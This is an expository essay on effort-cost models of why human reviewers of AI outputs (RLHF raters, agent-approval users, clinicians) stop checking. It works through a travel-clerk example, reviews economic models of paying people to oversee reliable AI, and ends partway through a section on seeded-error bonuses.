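# Effort-cost models of when human reviewers stop checking AI outputs

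## Why people are asked to check AI and what counts as a lapse

Effort-cost models are theories from cognitive science about when people do mental work and when they avoid it. In these models, people think hard when they expect the benefit to outweigh the effort. Psychologists built most of them for laboratory tasks unrelated to AI. Applied to AI review, they could explain a common failure, in which a person whose job is to catch an AI system's mistakes reads the output, finds it plausible and lets it through.

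A reviewer is a person who has to judge, approve or correct an AI's output or action. A check is the effort a reviewer spends, beyond reading and accepting the output, to find out whether it is right. For example, a reviewer can check an AI's summary of a lease by opening the lease to see whether the notice period is three months.

### Three kinds of reviewing job

Some reviewers rate outputs that developers then use to train a model, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes RLHF in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers. Paid raters, often crowdworkers or contractors, then compare pairs of outputs and record which they prefer, and developers use those choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score any answer. Finally, developers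 tune the language model to produce answers that score well. The rater's choice goes into the data, usually with no record of how closely the rater looked.

Checking AI output can be slow. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 people recruited online used web searches to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were factually accurate. They checked about 25 sentences an hour and were right 75.1% of the time, while an AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the same sentences.

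When raters skip checks in this job, the resulting errors may not average out as more raters are added. In an invented example, raters who check prefer a correct answer to a fluent wrong one 80% of the time, and raters who skim prefer it only 30% of the time. If 70% of the labels come from skimming, the correct answer wins 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 45% of the comparisons, and the reward model learns to score the wrong answer higher. Hiring more raters of the same sort would only make the 45% estimate more precise. The example follows the reasoning of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, who hypothesize that preference data average over the states raters were in when they chose, including their attention, and that distortions in one direction remain after averaging. They have not yet tested this.

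Some evidence suggests that careless or empty answers matter in practice. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, left out the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. That is a large effect, but inconsistency doesn't prove that anyone skipped a check, because people with no settled opinion also give different answers on different days.

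A different kind of reviewer approves the actions of an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps by itself, such as editing files, running commands or making purchases. Many agents stop at certain steps to show an approval prompt, a request that the user allow or refuse one action. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that while trying to get the task finished, the user must also judge each step like an expert, keep the agent's plan in mind and foresee what might go wrong. Meanwhile, the agent produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than anyone can read them. The result is known as approval fatigue, in which users keep clicking "allow" but stop paying close attention to what they are allowing.

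Some professionals sign off work that an AI helped to produce. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, give the example of a radiologist who corrects errors in an AI-written report on a particular patient. The law often requires this kind of oversight. The EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and according to Mitchell and colleagues, overseers are expected to watch for anomalies, stay alert to their own tendency to over-trust the system, and override it when necessary. They add that such rules rarely address whether a person can realistically do all this for every decision.

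Checking an AI tool's output sometimes takes as much work as doing the task without the tool. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a study of public defenders, describes AI tools that search video evidence. A lawyer would have to watch hours of footage in detail to verify that the tool missed nothing, which would leave little point in using it.

### Scalable oversight still needs someone to pay attention

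Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is hard for people to judge. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) gives two common definitions. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues defined it as using limited amounts of human oversight effectively to align the training of AI models. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues defined it as supervising systems that might outperform us on most of the skills a task needs. A reviewer can run into either the scarcity of human time in the first definition or the difficulty in the second.

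The *Cognitive Science* research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, describes the general strategy of turning a hard judgement into an easier one that people can make reliably. For example, an AI assistant might point out flaws in the output to the human rater, or two strong models might debate the answer while a person judges which one won. Debate seems to help people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it.

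A debate helps a judge only if the judge follows it. Someone who skims both sides and picks the more confident debater submits the same kind of verdict as someone who worked through the arguments. Similarly, an AI assistant's list of flaws doesn't help a rater who doesn't open it. These methods make a check take less effort or make it more likely to succeed, but they don't make the reviewer carry it out.

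Jain and colleagues' study also shows how much can depend on a small amount of human work. They accepted the AI fact-checker's verdict wherever its confidence was above a threshold and sent only the remaining 280 of 1,918 sentences to people. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote of the human raters 71.3%. Using the human votes for those sentences raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, a gain of about thirty sentences. If the raters had put little effort into those 280, the gain could easily have disappeared.

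Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols of this sort in production. They expect AI to produce too much output for humans to review long before experts become unable to understand it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

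UK AISI lists limited attention, along with cognitive biases and flawed reasoning, among the reasons human judges may introduce systematic errors into a training signal. It also warns that when nearly all the items a reviewer sees are fine, it is hard to stay attentive enough to catch the rare bad one, and it invites research on remedies. Another of its open questions, close to the subject of effort-cost models, is whether people can learn how much time a given judgement deserves. Ideally they would decide quickly when a case is very easy or so hard that more thought won't help, but nobody has established whether people judging AI outputs do this.

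Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, a group that includes researchers at the institute, took this further in their 2026 paper *AI alignment is a human problem*. They argue that human supervision of AI is limited in five ways: people's judgements are biased and vary with context; people disagree about values; they can attend to and review only so much; they have limited ability to work out what would have happened otherwise; and they struggle to verify work beyond their own expertise.

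Attention and expertise count as separate problems here because a reviewer who could find the error but doesn't look needs a different remedy from one who looks but can't find it.

Approval fatigue is also a recognized problem. In May 2026, Singapore hosted talks on AI safety with researchers, companies and government institutes from 13 countries. The guidance on agents that followed is based on the premise that people cannot approve every action in a long chain. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky and reversible the action is. Anthropic and Perplexity each told a US government consultation that approval fatigue is a core vulnerability, because users who get used to the prompts approve actions without scrutiny and the safeguard stops working. In the same consultation, Microsoft proposed sending people only the actions with a high impact or an uncertain outcome.

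### What counts as a lapse

A lapse occurs when a reviewer accepts an output without doing the check the task called for. This definition depends only on what the reviewer did, so a lapse can be harmless. A radiologist who signs an AI report without looking at the scan has lapsed even if the report is correct. When most outputs are correct, most lapses result in no error that would reveal them. Overreliance, by contrast, means accepting an AI output that is wrong, which a reviewer can do even after a proper check.

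*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition, in which people stay involved in the work but accept outputs without sufficiently evaluating their substance. The 12 regular AI users interviewed for the paper differed in how much they noticed themselves doing this. One knew quite well that they were not evaluating the output and called it a problem of discipline. Another said that when busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." Both cases count as lapses if the task called for a check, but whether it did is often debatable, since a throwaway email, for example, does not need close checking.

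A reviewer can approve an AI's error because they didn't check, checked too shallowly, or checked properly but couldn't see the error. These three failures look the same from outside. Suppose a café manager's AI assistant drafts the weekly order to suppliers with twice as much oat milk as the café needs. The manager might approve it unread, or glance at the total, see that it is about the usual amount, and approve it. Or the manager might compare every line with the stockroom and still approve it, not knowing that the supplier has switched from cases of six cartons to cases of twelve. In all three cases, the supplier receives the same order and the assistant's log contains the same click.

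Studies that count only wrong acceptances have this difficulty. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The drops indicate heavy overreliance, but we can't tell from them whether the readers looked less carefully at the images or looked carefully and then deferred to the suggestion over what they saw.

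Eye tracking tells us a little more. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes how Kundel and Nodine tracked the gaze of radiologists searching chest X-rays for lung nodules, with no AI involved. If the radiologist's eyes never landed on a missed nodule, they called the miss a search error. If the eyes came within 2.8 degrees of it for less than 600 milliseconds, they called it a recognition error, and if the eyes stayed longer, a decision error. Roughly 30% of the errors were search errors, 25% were recognition errors and 45% were decision errors. These categories match the café manager's three failures only loosely, since a gaze of 700 milliseconds doesn't prove that someone checked properly, but in a large share of the misses the radiologist had looked straight at the nodule.

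In clinical software, too, people who verify less follow bad automated advice more often, according to *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. This is what one would expect if not checking is a large part of the problem. Yet some participants followed bad advice after opening enough information to see that it was wrong. In a controlled study by Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 people worked with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a hidden defect. Participants often missed the defect while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and some had the evidence but misread it.

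The effort-cost account mainly concerns not checking and checking too shallowly, because the reviewer could have done more and didn't. Extra effort would not have helped the manager who had never heard about the new case size. Making checks easier won't always help such a reviewer either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) built an interface that spelled out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

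The boundary between being unable to catch errors and not checking is not strict, because the first can lead to the second. A manager who has gone through the order line by line for months and still gets the oat milk wrong may reasonably conclude that checking is pointless, and stop. Effort-cost models can account for this. In the expected value of control, a leading model of this kind, the benefit of effort depends on how much the effort changes the outcome.

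### Four candidate predictors

If checking is a choice about effort, four things should help predict when reviewers stop. The first is reward, meaning what the reviewer stands to gain by checking or lose by not checking. The manager has more reason to check the order in a week when the café is catering a wedding. The second is error salience, meaning how easily someone who looks at the output will notice the error. A mistaken order for 500 litres of milk is easier to notice than an order for skimmed milk instead of whole. The third is fatigue, because comparing figures for ten minutes is harder at the end of a double shift than on a quiet morning. The fourth is the AI's past accuracy. After forty correct orders in a row, the manager expects the next one to be correct too and sees little to gain from checking it.

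People who use AI describe much of this without referring to any theory. People interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said they checked high-priority work more carefully and checked less carefully when rushed. One stopped examining the output "once I know it is doing a good job." Another started checking again after an AI cited an article that did not exist. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes clinicians as least likely to catch a system's errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once, and when they are near the end of a shift.

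Interviews can't show how much each of the four matters, or whether effort connects them. A rushed person has less time as well as less willingness to think, and a person who trusts a reliable system may just be right about it. Several interviewees also recognised their lapses only after an output had gone visibly wrong, so the lapses they could describe were probably not a representative sample.

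## How effort-cost models turn checking into a choice

Effort-cost models combine four influences on a reviewer into a single calculation: reward, error salience, fatigue and the AI's past accuracy. Some of the resulting predictions are hard to guess from each influence alone.

### The expected value of control

Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, proposed a formula for how people decide how much cognitive control to apply to a task. Cognitive control is the mental work of pursuing a goal despite distraction or habit. A standard test of it is the Stroop task, in which a person might see the word GREEN printed in red and have to name the colour of the letters. Naming the colour takes control because reading the word is automatic and is what people do when they get no instruction.

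The expected value of control, or EVC, is:

EVC(signal, state) = Σ [Pr(outcome | signal, state) × Value(outcome)] − Cost(signal)

A signal is a piece of mental work done at a particular intensity, such as a quick or careful comparison of the dates in a booking with those in the customer's email. The state is the person's situation, including the task's difficulty and their motivation. The EVC of a signal is the sum (Σ) of each possible outcome's probability multiplied by its value, minus the cost of the signal. According to the theory, people apply whichever signal has the highest EVC.

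The value of an outcome includes what it makes possible later. Shenhav and colleagues define it as the immediate reward plus γ times the best EVC available afterwards, where γ is a number between zero and one that sets how much future rewards count. For reviewers, the value of a check therefore includes anything it teaches them about the AI that they will use later.

The theory's only assumption about the cost of control is that it rises with intensity. The main evidence that control has a cost is that people will delay a goal or give up some reward to avoid tasks that demand it. Their choices also make it possible to measure the cost in money. If someone turns down an extra 50 cents to avoid a task, the effort costs them at least 50 cents.

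Most of the 2013 paper is about the brain. Its central proposal is that one region, the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, estimates the expected value of control (EVC) and uses it to set the level of control. A model of reviewers needs the EVC formula but doesn't depend on which brain region does the estimating.

This choice need not be deliberate. In *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, Eder and Dignath (2019) discuss the worry that if an inner controller decides when to override a habit, something else must control that controller. They argue that EVC theory avoids this regress because local computations and feedback loops can determine when to override the habit. A reviewer could therefore stop checking without noticing any decision. One AI user told Dissanayake and colleagues that roughly this happens on busy days.

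### Where the cost comes from

The formula includes a cost for thinking. Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013), in *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance*, attribute this cost to the fact that some mental systems, especially the ones behind planning and self-control, can serve only a few tasks at a time. Using them for one task means giving up the next-best use. On this account, people experience that comparison as the unpleasant feeling of effort, which pushes them to do less of the current task.

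If so, the effort cost of a check depends on what else the reviewer could be doing. Checking the same booking has a higher effort cost when forty others are waiting or a more interesting problem is open in another window. Otto and Daw (2019), in *The opportunity cost of time modulates cognitive effort*, tested the idea by varying how much people could earn in timed tasks. When recent earnings were high, making each second worth more, people answered faster and made more errors. Otto and Daw interpret this as people withdrawing effort, though they also saw hints that the hurrying is partly a reflex.

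There is only weak evidence for the older explanation that mental work uses up a limited resource, leaving people with less of it after they exert self-control. Paap (2024), in *Cognitive Reserve?*, summarises two large multi-laboratory replication projects. One found an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant, and the other found a significant effect of 0.10. Effects this small would be a poor basis for explaining why reviewers stop checking.

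*An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* tries to combine the explanations. It lists energy, opportunity cost and the limited number of processing units as possible limits on effort, and adds the possibility that the units themselves weaken with time on task and overload. *Cognitive Control*, a review of the field, describes why some tasks feel more effortful than others as a question still under investigation. For a single check, though, it's enough to know how large the effort cost is, whatever causes it.

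### When one check is worth making

Suppose a clerk at a travel agency approves group bookings that an AI has drafted. Let p be the share of bookings the clerk believes to be wrong, and d the efficacy of a check, meaning the chance that it finds an existing error. Let V be the clerk's personal stake, meaning what the clerk loses if a wrong booking goes through, and c the effort cost of the check.

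If the clerk accepts a booking unchecked, the expected loss is p × V. If the clerk checks it, some errors still slip past, and the expected loss is p × (1 − d) × V, plus the cost c. Checking is better when

p × d × V > c

This is the EVC formula with two signals (check or accept) and two outcomes (a good or bad booking). Accepting is what happens if the clerk applies no control, just as reading the word is in the Stroop task.

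Suppose the clerk values the effort of a check at 50 cents, a check finds 80% of errors, and the clerk would pay $20 to avoid letting a wrong booking through. Then checking is worthwhile only if the clerk believes the error rate is above 0.50 / (0.8 × 20), or about 3.1%. The $20 can include non-financial concerns, such as an awkward conversation with the boss or how much the clerk minds the thought of a school group stranded at an airport.

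The agency has more at stake than the clerk, because a wrong booking costs it $2,000 in new flights. If it also counts the cost of a check as 50 cents, it wants the clerk to check whenever the error rate is above 0.50 / (0.8 × 2,000), or about 0.03%. At an error rate of 1%, a check saves the agency $16 on average but saves the clerk only 16 cents, so it is sensible for the clerk to skip a check that the agency would want done. Payment schemes are one way to bring the clerk's incentives closer to the agency's.

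Similar calculations appear in several recent papers on AI. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) also gives the worker and the institution separate payoffs, and it includes the effort of redoing the task after finding an error, which the inequality above leaves out. If fixing a booking costs the clerk $5 of effort, catching an error saves only $15, and the threshold rises from 3.1% to about 4.2%. If fixing the booking is as unpleasant for the clerk as the consequences of letting the error through, the clerk has no selfish reason to check at any error rate. I think this reason for lapses is underrated, because the person who finds a problem is often the one who has to fix it.

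*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a slightly different decision, in which the person either accepts the AI's answer or works out their own. The person defers to the AI unless their own chance of being right exceeds the AI's by more than the effort cost divided by the stakes. With an effort cost of 50 cents and stakes of $20, that margin is 2.5 percentage points, so a person who would be right 92% of the time defers to an AI that is right 90% of the time. The margin shrinks as the stakes rise, but it disappears only if the effort cost is zero.

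Nobody appears to have fitted an EVC model to data from people checking AI outputs, so applying the theory to review is an inference. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), which models how people check AI-assisted judgments, reports simulations but no human data. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, connects reliance to effort discounting and argues that studies need to measure both the value of a decision and the effort of getting it right. Without these measurements, the theory is too easy to defend, because researchers can explain any lapse afterward by assuming that the effort cost was high.

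### How long a check should last

Real checks can be quick or thorough. Suppose that if the clerk checks for e minutes, the probability of finding an existing error is 1 − exp(−ke). Each further minute then finds the same fraction of the remaining errors, and k sets that fraction. Returns diminish because, as *Delegation and Verification Under AI* points out, early checking catches the obvious errors, while deeper checking means redoing calculations or asking an expert. Suppose also that each minute has an effort cost of λ for the clerk, for a total of λe.

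The clerk wants to maximise pV(1 − exp(−ke)) − λe. At any moment, checking brings in pVk × exp(−ke) per minute and costs λ per minute, so the clerk should go on until the two are equal. Solving for e gives the best amount of effort:

e* = (1/k) ln(pVk/λ)

If pVk is below λ, even the first second costs more than it brings, and the best effort is zero.

To match the earlier example, let a minute of checking cost 25 cents and find 55% of the errors that remain (k is about 0.805). Two minutes then cost 50 cents and find 80% of errors. With the stake still at $20, the results are:

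| Believed error rate (assumed correct) | Best length of check | Share of errors caught | Share of all bookings that go out wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 139 seconds | 84% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 87 seconds | 69% | 1.6% |
| 2% | 19 seconds | 22% | 1.6% |
| 1% | none | none | 1.0% |

Checking now stops at about 1.6% rather than 3.1%, because a quick look can be worthwhile when a full two-minute check isn't.

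The last column shows that the share of bookings that go out wrong stays the same as the AI improves from 10% errors to 2%. The clerk checks less, and the extra missed errors exactly cancel the AI's improvement. (The share that gets through is λ/(Vk), which doesn't contain p.) The agency sees an improvement only once the clerk has stopped checking altogether. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which models a worker checking AI drafts, makes the same prediction for workers who judge the error rate correctly. It also predicts that checking time falls linearly with the logarithm of the error rate. In the travel example, each halving of the error rate takes 52 seconds off the check. The exact cancellation depends on the assumed curves, but under other curves too, anyone who checks less as the AI improves loses some of the improvement.

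The definite stopping point also depends on the shape of the cost curve. With a cost of λe, every second of checking costs the same, including the first. As the believed error rate falls, the benefit of that first second shrinks until it is smaller than the cost, and the clerk stops checking. If the cost curve instead starts flat, as it does when the cost is proportional to e², the first instant of checking costs almost nothing, so a little checking is worthwhile at any error rate above zero. The clerk's checks then get shorter as the AI improves, roughly halving each time a low error rate halves, but they never stop entirely.

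A cost curve that bends upwards can still produce a stopping point if it is already rising at zero effort. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* includes such an example, in which verification level s has a cost of s + s²/2. Shenhav and colleagues assume only that cost rises with intensity, so their theory is compatible with both a sudden stop and a gradual decline in reviewers' checking.

Just starting a check often takes effort, for example to find the customer's original email. This makes the clerk stop checking more abruptly. If finding the email takes effort worth 10 cents to the clerk, the best check shortens to about 53 seconds as the clerk's estimate of the error rate falls to 3.2%. Below that rate, the clerk doesn't check at all.

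Abrupt stops would be easy to miss in group data. If a hundred clerks each stop suddenly but on different days, the average amount of checking declines smoothly. Averages may be similarly misleading in research on the vigilance decrement, the decline in detecting rare events over time on a monitoring task. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) write in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that group performance usually drops steeply at first and then levels off, but individuals rarely follow that curve. A smooth average is therefore poor evidence against sudden stops, though the irregular individual records don't prove that anyone stopped suddenly.

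### How a reviewer can stop and never restart

So far the clerk's belief about the error rate has been fixed, but in practice it comes from experience. A simple way to model this is to treat the clerk's starting estimate of 10% as if it came from ten earlier bookings, one of them wrong. After n more bookings that all turn out correct, the estimate is 1/(10 + n).

In the simpler version of the example, a check costs 50 cents and is worth making only when the chance of an error is above 3.125%. After 22 correct bookings, the clerk's estimate of that chance is 1/32, exactly at the threshold. After the 23rd, it falls to 1/33, or about 3.0%, and checking is no longer worthwhile. A clerk with a firmer starting belief, whose initial 10% estimate came from ten errors in a hundred bookings, would need 221 correct bookings to fall below the threshold.

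A run of 23 bookings that all seem correct is not unusual, even when the AI is worth checking. Suppose the AI is really wrong 5% of the time, so that each check saves the clerk 80 cents on average and costs 50. The chance that the first 23 bookings are all correct is 0.95²³, or 31%. The chance that they all seem correct is about 39%, because the clerk's checks miss a fifth of the errors. Clerks who start with such a run would stop too early by their own standards. Others would stop later, after finding an error or two and then having a longer clean run.

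Once the clerk stops checking, the estimate stays at 3.0% unless an error comes back, because unchecked bookings provide no other new evidence about the AI. If an update makes the AI wrong 15% of the time, the bookings may look as tidy as before. In EVC theory, people keep their current level of control until they detect a change, such as an error, negative feedback or a conflict between possible responses, and accepting a plausible booking usually produces no such change.

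Laboratory tasks often avoid this problem because participants get feedback after each trial. *Computational Link Between Motivational Factors and Cognitive Deficits in Depression* (Stolicyn, Romaniuk and colleagues, 2026) describes an EVC model of a memory task with such feedback. After an error, the simulated participants judge the task to be harder and put in more effort on the next trial. A clerk who has stopped checking can make the same error many times without getting that feedback.

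Only reviewers who overestimate the AI fall into this trap, because they stop checking and so never correct the belief. Those who underestimate it keep checking, find few errors and revise their estimate. *Counting the Bandages* therefore advises workers who must be wrong about their AI to be wrong "in the paranoid direction", and notes that the error rate has to be estimated from audited drafts.

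The same thing can happen with efficacy. Stolicyn and colleagues' model has a separate term for how much people believe their effort affects the result, and this belief can be too low even when effort would help. A reviewer who has decided that checks never catch anything will stop checking, and so won't find the errors that could correct that belief.

Being more far-sighted only partly solves the reviewer's problem. If γ is above zero, a check has some value for what it reveals about the AI as well as for the error it might catch, so it's worth checking for a while below 3.1%. But after a long enough clean run, the clerk stops anyway, because the chance of learning anything that would change the clerk's behaviour is too small to justify the effort. A more reliable remedy is an error that comes to light without a check, such as when a customer phones about the wrong dates. That helps only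 with errors that someone notices, so a reviewer could end up well informed about the AI's glaring mistakes but not its subtle ones.

### Predictions for the four predictors

Reward enters the formula through V, so doubling the clerk's stake to $40 halves the threshold, from 3.1% to 1.6%. When the length of a check can vary, doubling the stake adds 52 seconds to any check the clerk was already making. Doubling the believed error rate or halving the cost per minute has exactly the same effect, because the three appear in the formula only through pV/λ. This strict prediction would be easy to disprove by experiment if it were wrong.

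To increase checking, a reward has to depend on catching errors. A higher flat wage changes neither side of the inequality. A higher payment for each booking processed could even reduce checking, because reviewers would give up more pay for every minute they spent on a check. Higher earnings similarly made people hurry in Otto and Daw's tasks.

As errors become easier to see, the predicted time spent checking first rises and then falls, while the share of errors caught keeps rising. Take a clerk who believes that 5% of bookings are wrong. If a minute of checking would find fewer than about 22% of the errors, the clerk shouldn't bother. The longest checks, about 88 seconds, come when a minute finds roughly half of the errors. If a minute finds 95%, the clerk needs only 50 seconds. A short check can therefore mean either that the clerk has nearly given up or that the job is easy. *Counting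 the Bandages* predicts that sources, tests and displays of what has changed will reduce both the errors that get through and the total time spent, while a more accurate AI mainly saves time.

A separate check is less valuable when some errors are so obvious that the clerk would notice them just by reading the booking. If reading alone catches 60% of errors and reading plus a check catches 80%, the check adds only 20 percentage points, and the threshold rises from 3.1% to 12.5%. The clerk may therefore skip checks that would have found less obvious errors.

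Fatigue can raise the effort cost of a check, make the check less effective, or both. If a tired clerk finds checking twice as costly, the threshold rises from 3.1% to 6.3%. If the clerk also catches only 60% of errors, it rises to 8.3%. If fatigue is only a growing wish to do something else, a large enough stake should bring a tired reviewer back to full performance. If the processing units have weakened, as *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* proposes, a higher stake might restore the effort but not all of the accuracy. Hemmerich and colleagues report that rewards improve performance in monitoring tasks, but only briefly, which seems hard to explain by opportunity cost alone.

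The AI's past accuracy affects checking by shaping what the reviewer believes about its error rate, and that belief may be wrong. Suppose the AI's true error rate is 10% but the clerk believes it is 5%. The clerk then checks each booking for 87 seconds instead of 139, and the share of bookings that go out wrong rises from 1.6% to 3.1%. Someone timing the work would see a clear gain in productivity. *Counting the Bandages* gives a numerical example in which the over-trusting worker appears to save about 12 minutes per task. The paper predicts that over-trust makes work faster but worse.

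Because p, d and V multiply, a very low value of one can make the others almost irrelevant. If the clerk believes that one booking in a thousand is wrong, raising the stake from $20 to $200 increases the value of a check from 1.6 cents to 16 cents, still well short of 50. A bonus for catching errors likewise adds little if the clerk has almost no chance of finding them. Laboratory tasks without AI provide some support for this kind of interaction. In *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation* (2021), Frömer, Lin and colleagues found that higher rewards generally sped up correct responses more when performance affected whether people got the reward.

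Fatigue should be most likely to stop a reviewer who is already close to the threshold. If the effort cost doubles from 50 cents to $1, a clerk who expects 10% errors still gains from checking, since a check is worth $1.60. A clerk who expects 5% errors stops, because a check is worth only 80 cents. So after the same long shift, a reviewer might stop checking a good AI but keep checking a poor one. High stakes should protect against fatigue in a similar way. Hemmerich and colleagues mention a study of mammogram reading in which the ability to detect signs of cancer didn't decline over time, and suggest that stakes affect motivation. However, people who read mammograms also differ from laboratory volunteers in training and experience.

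An experiment that records only checking time could miss these interactions even if the model is correct. In the formula for the best length of a check, the logarithm turns the product of p and V into a sum. A higher stake therefore adds the same number of seconds whether the AI is wrong 5% of the time or 10%, as long as the reviewer is still checking. The interaction appears in which reviewers check at all and in how many errors they catch.

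## Economic models of paying people to check a reliable AI

The travel agency wants its clerk to check far more bookings than the clerk has reason to. It can't pay for checks because it can't see them. A correct booking looks the same whether the clerk compared every date with the customer's email or approved it unread. Economists call this a hidden-effort problem, in which the employer wants effort but can pay only for results.

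A reliable AI makes it harder to motivate reviewers with pay because it produces good results without their help. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, modelled a firm that chooses whether a person or an AI gets the final say. If the firm wants the person to make an effort, it is more likely to let the person decide and to invest less in the AI's reliability. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, reached a similar conclusion with a model in which people try less as the AI gets more accurate, so a better algorithm can make the combined result worse. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, found that better AI can raise workers' pay because investments succeed more often even when the worker slacks off. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) connects Athey and colleagues'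 result to scalable oversight.

### The contracting paradox

Bastani and Cachon (2025) described a "human-AI contracting paradox", in which paying people to oversee an AI gets more expensive as the AI gets more reliable. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. In their model, the AI is wrong with probability p. The reviewer chooses an effort level e, which costs c(e), and finds and fixes an existing error with probability q(e). Extra effort brings diminishing returns. The reviewer knows p and q. The employer can base pay on which outputs are correct, but pay can't be negative.

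Suppose the agency pays a bonus b for every booking that turns out right, and the clerk has no other reason to care. A little more effort earns the clerk an extra bonus only if the AI made an error and the extra effort catches it. The clerk therefore keeps checking until

b × p × q′(e) = c′(e)

where q′(e) is the gain in detection from a little more effort and c′(e) is the cost of that effort. To get a given level of effort, the agency has to set b at c′(e) / (p × q′(e)), which grows in proportion to 1/p.

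In the earlier example, a minute of checking cost the clerk 25 cents and found 55% of the remaining errors, so a two-minute check found 80%. At two minutes, further checking raises that share at a rate of about 16 percentage points a minute. The bonus that keeps the clerk checking for two minutes is 0.25 / (0.161 × p), or about $1.55 divided by the error rate p. A wrong booking costs the agency $2,000.

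| AI's error rate | Bonus needed per correct booking | Average saving to the agency per check |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $15.53 | $160 |
| 1% | $155 | $16 |
| 0.1% | $1,553 | $1.60 |

The agency pays this bonus on almost every booking, because almost every booking is right. At a 10% error rate, the checks save far more than they cost, but at 1% they cost about ten times what they save. The agency should stop paying for checks once the error rate falls to about 3%.

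A partly AI-generated summary of Bastani and Cachon's work in Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine, lists three ways a rational firm might respond. It might limit or delay its use of advanced AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. The third can save money in the travel example. If the agency has to buy either a two-minute check or none, an AI that is wrong 6% of the time costs it about $50 a booking in bonuses and missed errors. An AI that is wrong 3% of the time costs about $60, because the agency no longer buys checks. If the agency can buy shorter checks, it no longer prefers the less reliable AI, but it gains nothing from reducing the error rate from 10% to 2.5%, because the total stays at about $50.

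The summary also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, and the formula supports this. If an AI with a 1% error rate makes all its mistakes in one recognisable tenth of the bookings, the error rate there is 10%, and the agency can pay $15.53 for those and nothing for the rest.

### How general the paradox is

Many common pay schemes have the same weakness. If the agency verifies only a random tenth of bookings, it saves on verification but has to make the bonus ten times as large. Yin and colleagues' result also covers bonuses for reaching an overall accuracy target and pay that depends on agreement with other reviewers. They prove that under any such scheme, the expected payment to a reviewer who doesn't mind risk must be at least C × log(1/p), where C depends on the effort required.

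This lower bound grows without limit as the error rate falls, but very slowly. With the clerk's numbers, C is about 31 cents, so the minimum per booking is 72 cents at a 10% error rate, $1.43 at 1%, $2.15 at 0.1% and $4.29 at one error in a million. Real schemes may cost more than the minimum, but the general theorem gives an employer much less reason for alarm than the 1/p result.

The proof also assumes a single payment rule that has to work at every error rate. An employer who knows the error rate can pay less by pooling bookings. At an error rate of 0.1%, the agency could offer about $1,900 for a batch of 1,000 bookings with no mistakes. A clerk who checks each booking for two minutes earns this 82% of the time, and a clerk who checks nothing earns it 37% of the time. The average cost is about $1.55 a booking, compared with $1,553 for separate bonuses. However, the batches have to get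 larger as the AI improves, the clerk must not find out about a mistake halfway through, and few people would like so much of their pay to depend on a single error.

The rule against negative pay matters just as much. Suppose the agency could fine the clerk $1,553 for each wrong booking. At an error rate of 0.1%, a clerk who checks for two minutes misses one error per 5,000 bookings, so the fines average 31 cents a booking. A wage of 81 cents a booking would cover the fines and the effort. Employers can rarely fine a clerk that much, but courts and professional bodies can impose large penalties on lawyers and doctors.

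### Paying people to catch seeded errors

Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers for catching seeded errors, known mistakes that the employer places among the real items. (They call these items sentinel tasks.) The employer makes the AI's output wrong on a random fraction ρ of items and pays a bonus b whenever the reviewer corrects one. For a reviewer who doesn't mind risk, the condition becomes

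ρ × b × q′(e) = c′(e)

With seeded errors, the bonus needed to keep the clerk checking no longer depends on the AI's error rate. If the agency seeds errors in 5% of bookings, a bonus of about $31 for each one caught keeps the clerk checking for two minutes. The agency pays the bonus on 4% of bookings, for an average of $1.24 per booking.

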